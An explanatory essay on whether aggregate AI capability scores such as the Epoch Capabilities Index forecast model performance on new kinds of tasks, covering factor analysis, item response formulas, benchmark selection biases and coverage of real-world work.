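# Whether Aggregate AI Capability Scores Forecast Performance on New Kinds of Tasks

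## How many benchmark scores become one number

An aggregate capability score is a single number that analysts compute from an AI model's results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as school mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software, with a rule for scoring them. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in other subjects, so a single ranking can stand in for dozens of separate results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such score and compares it to IQ.

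An aggregate score matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. Suppose a customs broker wants a model to fill in declarations for mixed cargo, which no benchmark tests, and a newly released model has a much higher aggregate score than the one the firm uses now. The broker might conclude only that the new model will do the job better than the old one, which is a forecast of order. A bolder forecast, of level, would給 a figure, such as nine in ten declarations without error on a trial set of past shipments. The boldest would expect the same success rate outside any test, on live shipments with missing papers and rules that change midway. Evidence for one of these forecasts may not settle the others.

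### The score matrix and the general factor

An aggregate score starts with a score matrix, a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are usually empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. An analyst can correlate two columns using the models that have scores in both. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that a model's standing on one benchmark doesn't help predict its standing on the other. If nearly all the correlations are positive, it makes sense to look for a general factor, the statistical dimension on which scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together across models.

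Factor analysis is the psychologists' way of finding it. In its simplest form, with every benchmark on a scale of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model is:

score = loading × general factor + error

Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores follow the factor, and each AI model has its own value of the factor. The error covers whatever is specific to that benchmark, such as awkward prompt wording or mistakes in the answer key. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance (its spread across models) that the factor accounts for. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, analysts add more factors.

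Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis and often gives similar rankings, but it has no error term. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) shows that principal component analysis amounts to factor analysis with every error set to zero. Each benchmark's quirks therefore become part of the capability estimate. Kearns expects this to do harm when someone applies the estimate to an unfamiliar benchmark.

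Both methods, in their usual form, need a full table and treat scores as straight-line functions of ability. Item response models, which come from educational testing, drop both requirements. They give the chance of success as

success = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model two units below it 12% of the time. The curve flattens at both ends, as real scores do when a test is far too hard or far too easy. An empty cell causes no trouble either, since analysts fit the formula only to the cells that have scores in them.

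### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies this formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Item response models normally use right or wrong answers to single questions, but many benchmarks don't have results available for each question, so Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a benchmark instead.

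The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. When some models have been tested on both of two benchmarks, their scores determine the benchmarks' positions relative to each other. The procedure can then compare models that share no benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but different slopes. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for odd datasets, while ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

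| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model whose only result is 72% on ARC-AGI would get an aggregate score near 150, and one whose only result is 39% on WeirdML would get a score near 140. The two models can be placed on the same scale even though they share no benchmark. Epoch AI would publish neither score, because it includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% are compatible with a wide range of abilities.

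The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. The forecasts stay the same if every ability and difficulty is increased by the same constant, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale using one benchmark. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI reports every other model's score with a 90% interval relative to those two.

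The effect of a point therefore depends on the benchmark. Under the formula, each point multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e raised to the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI but only about 2.2 on WeirdML. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless by themselves and offers comparisons instead. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

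Even the distances between models depend on an assumption. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of all such scales, points out that the choice of a logistic curve determines how much ability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data equally well and would space the models differently. The order of the models would stay largely the same, since the essay puts the correlation between a model's ECI and its rank at about 0.97. The index is therefore more reliable for judging which of two models is stronger than for judging how much stronger it is.

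### How dominant the general factor is

A single number summarizes benchmark scores fairly only if the general factor accounts for most of their variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) report the highest share from factor analysis, 65.6%, compared with the 40 to 50% usual in human samples. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. All the correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73.

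The general factor still leaves a third of the variance in scores unexplained. The tests had an average standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so even a prediction based on a model's exact position on the general factor would typically be off by about 12 points on an average test. The tests were also much alike. Nine of the twelve drew on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and scores on European history and US history correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the factor. A statistical model with only the general factor fitted the data badly, and they reached an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading and allowing for three pairs of closely related tests.

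A study of a wider range of tasks found a less unified structure. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, answering law-school admission questions and predicting the next word of a text. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (skill at predicting text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modelling but below average on the other two factors, a difference that a single number would hide. The statistical fit was poor with only 29 models, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the result of a factor analysis depends on the tasks included. The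 models also date from 2020 to early 2023, so the three factors are weak evidence about the structure of current models' capabilities.

The newest study supports the same conclusion about the choice of tasks. *CogBattery* (2026) covers 54 models on cognitive tasks for which human results exist. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance, and there was also a second dimension, though a further analysis of twelve key measures found only one. The first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside a model. Removing the effect of size from every task reduced the component's share of the variance to 27%. Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in the earlier studies is also largely a stand-in for model size. If so, the general factor may remain reliable when models differ mainly in size, but less so when they differ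 in how they were trained.

For benchmarks in current use, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation, which compares only the order of models, of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small drop is perhaps the best sign in these data that a ranking carries over from one subject to another. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, and some pairs share as few as five models. The correlations also depend on how much the models differ in ability. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models six years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Between models released at about the same time, agreement is probably lower than 0.73.

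### Fitting the table and forecasting beyond it

The difference between a model's actual score and the forecast is the residual, and residuals can be large even for benchmarks included in the index. In data that Epoch AI published with the ECI, an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 both have an ECI of 138.6. On a mock version of the AIME, a competition mathematics exam, Gemini scored 73% and Claude scored 40%. Two models with the same ECI get the same forecast, so the forecast must be off by at least 16 points for one of them.

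Researchers condense many residuals into a single figure of merit. The mean absolute error is their average size, ignoring the sign, and the median absolute error is the middle one when they stand in order of size. Residuals of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 points have a mean of 8 and a median of 4, so a low median can sit beside a very bad miss. The other common measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals ÷ sum of squared distances from the average score)

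R² equals 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average every time, and less than 0 for worse ones. It also depends on which models are in the sample, because errors of the same size lower R² more when the models' scores vary less. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 0.89 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and 0.31 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 12.

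Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes in their formula, then compared the formula's results with those same scores. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula summarises the table, though Ho and colleagues describe it as making good predictions on these benchmarks. The median correlation of 0.90 that Epoch AI finds between the ECI and the benchmarks behind it likewise measures how well the ECI summarises scores that were used to calculate it.

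Researchers test a forecasting formula by holding out some scores while they fit it, then comparing its forecasts with those scores. Psychologists use a harder standard called predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores forecast a separate outcome that the test should bear on, as a school entrance exam should bear on later grades. The customs broker needs predictive validity, but the table has no column for customs declarations. Without a difficulty and a slope for that task, the formula can't produce a forecast, however precisely Epoch AI has measured the new model's ability.

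## What makes a task new, and what a forecast for it needs

The newer a task is, the less information there is for forecasting a model's performance on it. Newness ranges from a single empty cell in the score matrix to a task unlike anything in the model's training.

| Degree of novelty | Example | Evidence about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing score | A new model hasn't taken ARC-AGI, but many others have | Difficulty and slope, from the other models' scores |
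| Left-out benchmark | An analyst computes an index without ARC-AGI, then uses it to forecast ARC-AGI scores | Other models' scores, which show how results on ARC-AGI rise with the index |
| Untried benchmark | Next year's AIME, before any model has sat it | Scores on earlier editions of the exam |
| New task type | Customs declarations for mixed cargo | No scores on anything similar |
| Task absent from training | A card game invented last week, with rules unlike any other's | No scores, and no practice by the model either |

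The last row describes what the model lacks, while the other rows describe what the analyst lacks. A task can be new to one but not the other. Customs forms may be common in a model's training data even though no benchmark covers them. The card game stops being new to the analyst once a few dozen models have played it.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations that are new to a system from situations that are also new to its developers. If a developer expects a model to be used for customs work and trains it on thousands of made-up declarations, real declarations will be new to the model only in their details. Chollet objects to large collections of benchmarks because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare a model for them, whereas a human intelligence test assumes that nobody has practised.

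### What papers mean by "held-out"

In forecasts for held-out tasks, "held-out" usually means that a model's score is missing or that a benchmark was left out. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's accuracy on 112 held-out tasks from its answers to as few as 16 questions. But 55 other models had already answered the questions in those tasks, and each question's difficulty and slope had been fitted to their answers. Only the answers of the ten models under test were missing. Likewise, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) keeps only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, and *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses correlations between benchmarks across models that had already been tested on them.

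Forecasting scores on a left-out benchmark is a harder test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all of 12 benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. For each economic benchmark, Zhu computed factors from the other eleven and used them to forecast scores on the one left out. Zhu still used real scores on the left-out benchmark to fit the forecasting formula, drawing on four-fifths of the configurations and checking the formula on the remaining fifth. The other three economic benchmarks also stayed among the inputs. Zhu says that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test, which the study did not run, and limits the study's claims to configurations that have been tested on the economic benchmarks.

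### Why ability alone doesn't fix a score

The aggregate score supplies only the ability in the logistic formula, σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)). We can try several values for the new task's difficulty and slope with two models whose abilities are 1 and 0 on an arbitrary scale.

| Difficulty | Slope | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 5% |
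| −1 | 0.1 | 55% | 52% |
| any | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With a slope of 1, the model with ability 1 does better at either difficulty, so the order stays the same. But the level changes, since that model succeeds almost nine times in ten on one task and about once in eight on the other. With a slope of 0.1, the order is still the same, but the gap is only about 2.5 percentage points and would take thousands of attempts to detect. With a slope of 0, ability has no effect on success, so there is no order. *BRIDGE* (2026), which ties difficulty to the time people need for a task, calls such a task uninformative. A negative slope, which a faulty answer key could produce, would put the weaker model ahead.

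Scores from other models fill the gap because an analyst can run the formula backwards. The natural logarithm of the odds of success equals slope × (ability − difficulty), so two models' scores are enough to solve for both unknowns:

slope = difference in log-odds ÷ difference in ability

difficulty = ability − log-odds ÷ slope

Scores of 88% and 73% correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 1. The slope is therefore (2 − 1) ÷ (1 − 0) = 1, the difficulty is 1 − 2 = −1, and a third model with an ability of 2 should score 95%. The calculation is sensitive to noise. If the first two models had scored 83% and 78% instead, the slope would be 0.32 and the third model's forecast would fall to 87%.

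Scores near zero help even less, because the curve is almost flat there. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks.

An untried benchmark has no scores to put into these equations. An analyst can borrow a difficulty and a slope from a similar benchmark, such as last year's edition of an exam, and assume that the new one is about as hard. A new task type has no similar benchmark to borrow from, although some researchers try to estimate difficulty from a task's description. For a task absent from training, even the ability estimate is in doubt, because it comes from tasks that may have been at least partly familiar to the model.

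### How a second ability can reverse the order

So far the worked example has assumed that every task depends on the same ability. Krumdick and colleagues use a version of the formula that replaces this single ability with a weighted sum of several. Suppose there are two abilities, coding and reading images. Model A has an ability of 1.25 in coding and 0 in reading images, and Model B has −0.5 in coding and 2 in reading images. If most of the benchmarks involve coding, the aggregate score might weight coding at 0.8 and reading images at 0.2. Model A's aggregate is then 1 and Model B's is 0, as before.

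A new task may draw on the two abilities in other proportions. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the chances of success are:

| Weight on coding | Weight on images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 56% | 82% |

Model B overtakes Model A when coding's weight falls below about 0.53. A buyer could not tell this from the aggregate scores, because they contain only the weighted sum.

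Ho and colleagues' formula forecast too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than forecast and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Google and Anthropic optimise for different skills. So if a Claude model and a Gemini model have the same aggregate score, the Claude model could do better on a coding task and the Gemini model could do better on an image task.

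### What evidence each claim needs

Forecasting how models will rank on a new task requires the fewest assumptions about that task. Success on it has to rise with the ability that the aggregate score measures, but its difficulty can be unknown. These forecasts can be tested by comparing pairs of models on task types outside the score and counting how often the model with the higher score does better. Guessing would be right for half the pairs. The useful pairs are those with close scores, where a buyer might hesitate between the two models.

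Research on image classifiers offers some evidence that model rankings carry over to new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested models on new images for the ImageNet benchmark. In one version of the new test, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place in the ranking. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a harder test using ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. However, researchers retrained the designs for ImageNot, whereas the broker's model would handle customs declarations without retraining.

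Rankings of language models are less stable, even when a general factor explains most of the variance in their scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both test models on scoring software vulnerabilities and attributing attacks to their perpetrators. Their rankings of the same 10 models had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the two rankings put about 65% of pairs of models in the same order. The disagreements coincided with different rules for extracting answers, recognising attackers' alternative names and awarding marks. A new task's scoring rules can likewise change a ranking that the models' abilities would otherwise have preserved.

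*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically moved six or seven places in rank between a commonsense benchmark and the practical tasks it might help to predict. This is stronger evidence against relying on a single benchmark than against relying on aggregate scores, which average out some of each benchmark's quirks.

A forecast of level also needs the difficulty and slope, and the size of the residuals on new task types shows how accurate it is. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) tested both kinds of forecast by fitting a formula with several abilities to questions from one area, such as mathematics, and applying it to questions from another. Forecasts of which models would answer a given question correctly carried over to some of the other areas. Forecasts of which questions a given model would answer correctly were much closer to guessing,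 and a forecast of level depends on knowing which questions are hard. Both results are 90th percentiles of accuracy, so the first describes the questions that suited the formula best, and the second is poor even though it comes from models that suited the formula relatively well.

Testing whether a score predicts success outside tests requires real-world outcomes. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which measures how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, includes a comparison with changes that companies really made. Across 12 models, the benchmark's ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking on real changes (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92), but the correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. The benchmark picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. LMArena, a general leaderboard based on users' preferences, did so in only 60%, though the researchers added that comparison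 after the fact.

A benchmark built for the purpose predicted the order of models outside the test fairly well, while a general ranking did little better than guessing. Neither figure measures how often a model's predictions about a company would be right. The broker would need comparable records from live shipments. To forecast a success rate, the broker would have to check the rate as well as the order.

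### Tasks that are hard to place

Some tasks combine a familiar skill with an unfamiliar format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied an open mathematics model and versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 percentage points. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model, first on one solved example to teach the format, then on the benchmark's questions without the answer key, treating each model's most frequent answer as correct. The gap almost vanished, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept a lead. Accuracy was nearly the same on questions left out of the extra training, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised answers.

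Familiarity with a format therefore acts like a second ability, and it can change how models rank as well as how high they score. Wording also affects performance, and *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reports an expected deviation of 10 to 50 percentage points on a newly worded question, depending on the model and the benchmark. All the models in that study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Wang and Heckel's main comparison used models of similar size, so these effects may be smaller in leading models. A forecast for an unfamiliar format should still state whether it concerns a first attempt or performance after elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to perform at its best.

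A long task made of familiar steps is harder to classify as new or familiar than it looks. Suppose that a declaration takes 50 steps and that a single uncorrected mistake spoils it. If mistakes are independent and neither model corrects its own, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of declarations, and one that gets 95% right completes 8%. A 4-point gap on single steps becomes a 53-point gap on the whole task. A third model that gets only 97% of steps right at first, but notices and repairs three-quarters of its mistakes, completes 69% of declarations, which is more than the model that gets 99% of steps right.

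Benchmarks that test steps separately don't measure this ability to recover, so a long task can be a new task type even when each of its parts is familiar. Scores on other long tasks reduce this problem. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had results. On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85. However, this was a forecast for a left-out benchmark, because METR had already run other models on the same tasks.

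Outsiders often cannot check whether a task was in a model's training data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, say that every major language model they had tested had detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a competition platform. They use the term "novelty assurance" for confidence that a model has never seen anything too close to the test. Without it, leaked benchmark answers can inflate the ability estimate and make forecasts for unfamiliar tasks too high, and the estimated difficulty of a leaked task can be too low. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that a fitted difficulty may reflect familiarity as well as other properties of the task.

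Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network, and would replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks from competitions. All of them worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, but their argument about leakage doesn't depend on who supplies the tasks. They acknowledge that if a test's questions stop being new after one use, later researchers can't repeat the test under the original conditions. The broker could draw a trial set from shipments more recent than the model's training data, though the training data might still include older declarations for nearly identical cargo.

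## Why benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks

The customs broker has no scores for declarations, and may fall back on a general argument for trusting an aggregate score:

1. The score forecasts results well on the benchmarks behind it.
2. Those benchmarks represent the tasks of interest.
3. Therefore the score forecasts results well on the tasks of interest.

The high correlations between benchmarks give some support to the opening premise, at least for how models rank. But the correlations come only from benchmark scores, so they can't show that the benchmarks represent other tasks. Whether they do depends on how people chose the benchmarks, and nobody chose them by drawing tasks at random.

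### What a random sample would allow

In psychological testing, the theory of domain sampling treats a test's questions as a random draw from a defined collection of possible questions, the domain. The test score is then an estimate of the score on the whole domain. The same reasoning would apply to an index if its benchmarks were a random draw from a collection of tasks. Suppose an analyst puts k benchmarks on a common scale and adds up the scores, and that pairs of tasks in the domain have an average correlation of r. The total then correlates with the average over the whole domain at

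√(k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With 15 benchmarks and r = 0.73, the median correlation among benchmarks in current use, this comes to 0.99. The correlation with one further task from the domain would be lower, about 0.84 on average, because each task has its own quirks. Fifteen benchmarks would therefore be enough to rank models fairly well on other tasks from the same domain.

Random sampling would also help forecast a model's level of performance. If a model completes 70 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a long list, its success rate on the whole list is probably between 61% and 79%, whether or not a general factor exists. But this is an average over the list, and the model's success rate on one kind of task, such as customs declarations, could be far from it.

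Lists of tasks to sample from do exist. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, contains 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, according to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). That study kept only regular computer tasks in computer-based occupations, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Anyone sampling from the list would still have to decide how to weight the tasks, for example by the number of workers, their wages or the requests people send to AI systems. *Working with AI* (2025), which estimates how far generative AI applies to each occupation, warns that hand-made sets of occupational tasks may not match how people actually use AI.

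Anyone who claims that a score forecasts performance on new tasks needs to specify which tasks they mean and how often each comes up. Including every conceivable task with equal weight doesn't work. According to the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A similar argument applies to forecasts of which model will do better. For every conceivable task on which Model A beats Model B, there is another with the same inputs and reversed scoring on which B beats A. If all these tasks count equally, any forecasting rule is right half the time. Forecasts can beat guessing only because real tasks are a small, orderly subset of conceivable tasks.

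The psychologist Egon Brunswik made a similar demand of experiments in the mid-twentieth century. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his method, representative design, as drawing stimuli at random from people's surroundings or creating stimuli that preserve the properties of those surroundings. Hoffrage and Hertwig recount one study in which a researcher interrupted a student during her ordinary day, on the street, on campus and at home, to ask what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik admitted that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it was more varied than anything a laboratory could offer.

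Critics replied that sampling situations is impossible, or at least difficult, and the Brunswik Society (2022) describes this objection as still current. O*NET's written task statements weaken the objection for paid work, though they omit most of the situation in which someone does the task. Robin Hogarth applied Brunswik's point to economics, arguing that abstract tests generalise only to "abstract realities". A benchmark of tidy customs puzzles would have the same limitation.

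### How tasks get into benchmarks

Even benchmarks presented as general are built from whatever tasks were available. Raji and colleagues (2021) call them samples of convenience in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their examples include GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018. SuperGLUE's creators publicly asked language researchers to propose tasks for this 2019 successor to GLUE, then rejected proposals with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to exhibit everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

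Selection also happens within benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their questions, and at least 27% relied wholly or partly on readily available data. The paper gives the example of the AIME, whose writers choose numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so a model's score on it would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers. Even if every benchmark sampled its questions randomly, each would represent only the kind of task its creators had in mind, and a collection of them would not necessarily represent work in general.

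Assembling benchmarks into an index involves further selection. For its index, Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning that top models' scores have not yet bunched near the maximum. These criteria are reasonable for tracking progress, and diversity also helps with forecasting, but several of the pressures on the choice of benchmarks can make a forecast too high or too low.

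One reason benchmarks are not a random sample is that they favor tasks that can be marked automatically. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out WebDev Arena, which reports Elo ratings (based on head-to-head comparisons). Developers can also use automatic marking to reward models during training, so models have probably had more practice on tasks with checkable answers. A forecast based on those tasks is likely to be too high for work that has no answer key, such as calming an angry client.

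Benchmarks tend to use short tasks because they cost less. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Small errors accumulate over many steps, so forecasts based on short questions will tend to overestimate performance on long tasks.

Dropping saturated benchmarks has the opposite effect on forecasts of performance level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, which it defines as no longer reliably separating the top models. Analysts who want to rank models have good reason to discard these. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) does so automatically by weighting each benchmark by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how much scores differ among the top ten recent models, how many recent models have a score, and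 how new those models are. A benchmark on which the leading models all score the same gets a weight of zero, however common that kind of task is at work.

Suppose an office has 100 tasks. Models A and B can both do 80 of them, and of the remaining 20, A can do 15 and B can do 5. A benchmark made only from those 20 tasks gives scores of 75% and 25%, but the success rates across the office are 95% and 85%. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, but it underestimates both success rates and shows a gap of 50 percentage points instead of 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by including older benchmarks as well as unsaturated ones.

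Some benchmark designers keep only questions that current models get wrong, which guarantees low scores at launch. It can also change how models rank. For example, suppose two models would each answer 60% of the candidate questions correctly, with unrelated errors. If the designer keeps only the questions that Model A fails, Model A scores 0% and Model B scores 60%.

Finally, developers train towards well-known benchmarks, so forecasts for other tasks can be too high, especially for the models whose developers do this most. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. The true gap between open and proprietary models may be wider than the gap in their index scores. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

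There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Customs declarations are routine office work, which suggests that a forecast from hard benchmarks will be too low. They also involve many steps and missing documents, which suggests that the forecast will be too high.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

Researchers can check how well benchmarks represent paid work by matching their tasks to O*NET. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 benchmarks of AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to sort the tasks, and a check of 90 examples by two people found about 90% agreement. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of work that people do mostly on computers hardly appeared:

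| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to "methodological convenience", since researchers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. The need for a computer doesn't explain the gaps. The benchmarks touch 85.4% of the work skills in the study, but most of the effort goes into getting information and working with computers, and very little into interacting with other people.

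Hudson used a much larger collection, 452 public benchmarks of many kinds, and found none for physical and managerial work activities. Even a benchmark designed around occupations can miss most of what a job involves. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers two of the ten work activities relevant to economists and one of the ten relevant to purchasing coordinators.

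These studies measure which tasks benchmarks cover, and they show that benchmark data contain little evidence about whether forecasts hold for management or law. The forecasts could still be accurate there, since models that program well might also do legal work well.

### Nine tests of one ability and one of another

A lopsided collection of benchmarks can still produce impressive statistics. Suppose that AI models differ in two independent abilities, analysing text and negotiating, each with a standard deviation of 1. Nine benchmarks measure text analysis perfectly and one measures negotiating perfectly. Adding up the scores gives

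total = 9 × text analysis + 1 × negotiating

The variance of the total is 81 + 1 = 82, so its standard deviation is about 9.06. Its correlation with text analysis is 9 ÷ 9.06, or 0.99, and with negotiating 1 ÷ 9.06, or 0.11. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the total ranks 96% of pairs of models correctly for text analysis but only 54% for negotiating, where guessing would get 50%.

Yet a single dimension explains 90% of the variance in the ten benchmarks, because scores on nine of them rise and fall together. If five benchmarks measured each ability, a single dimension would explain only 50% of the variance for the same models. The share of variance explained therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks as well as on the models. More sophisticated methods also miss the ability that the lone benchmark measures. The first principal component gives that benchmark no weight, and an item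 response model with one ability would probably give it a slope near zero.

### Whether a general factor makes the choice harmless

Real benchmarks are less extreme than this example, since nearly all of them correlate positively. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed a general factor of human intelligence in 1904, thought the choice of tests hardly mattered, a principle he called the indifference of the indicator. As Jensen (1984) explains it, an infinite variety of tests could measure the general factor. RIOT IQ (2025), a company that sells an IQ test, adds that the tests must include several types of cognitive question. On this view, a set of benchmarks doesn't have to be random as long as it is broad.

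Suppose that the two abilities in the example, text analysis and negotiating, correlate at 0.68, the median for benchmarks in different categories. Even with nine text analysis benchmarks and only one for negotiating, the total's correlation with negotiating rises from 0.11 to 0.73. The total then puts 76% of pairs of models in the right order for negotiating, which would be useful to a buyer who needs only the order.

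This reply assumes that the new task depends on the general factor about as strongly as the benchmarks do. The figure of 0.68 comes from benchmarks that people chose because they were easy to mark, inexpensive and widely used. It is weak evidence about negotiation, because tests of negotiation rarely have any of those advantages.

The reply also assumes that the general factor has the same make-up in the new task as in the benchmarks. According to *Spearman's Plurality of Sub-factors*, Spearman conceded that the factor might combine two things, such as ability and zeal, as long as their influence stayed in a constant ratio across all tests. Suppose every benchmark draws equally on subject knowledge and on skill with short written questions, and the two are independent. A single factor would fit the scores perfectly, but it would correlate at only 0.71 with a task that needed subject knowledge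 alone. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the ratio would stay the same.

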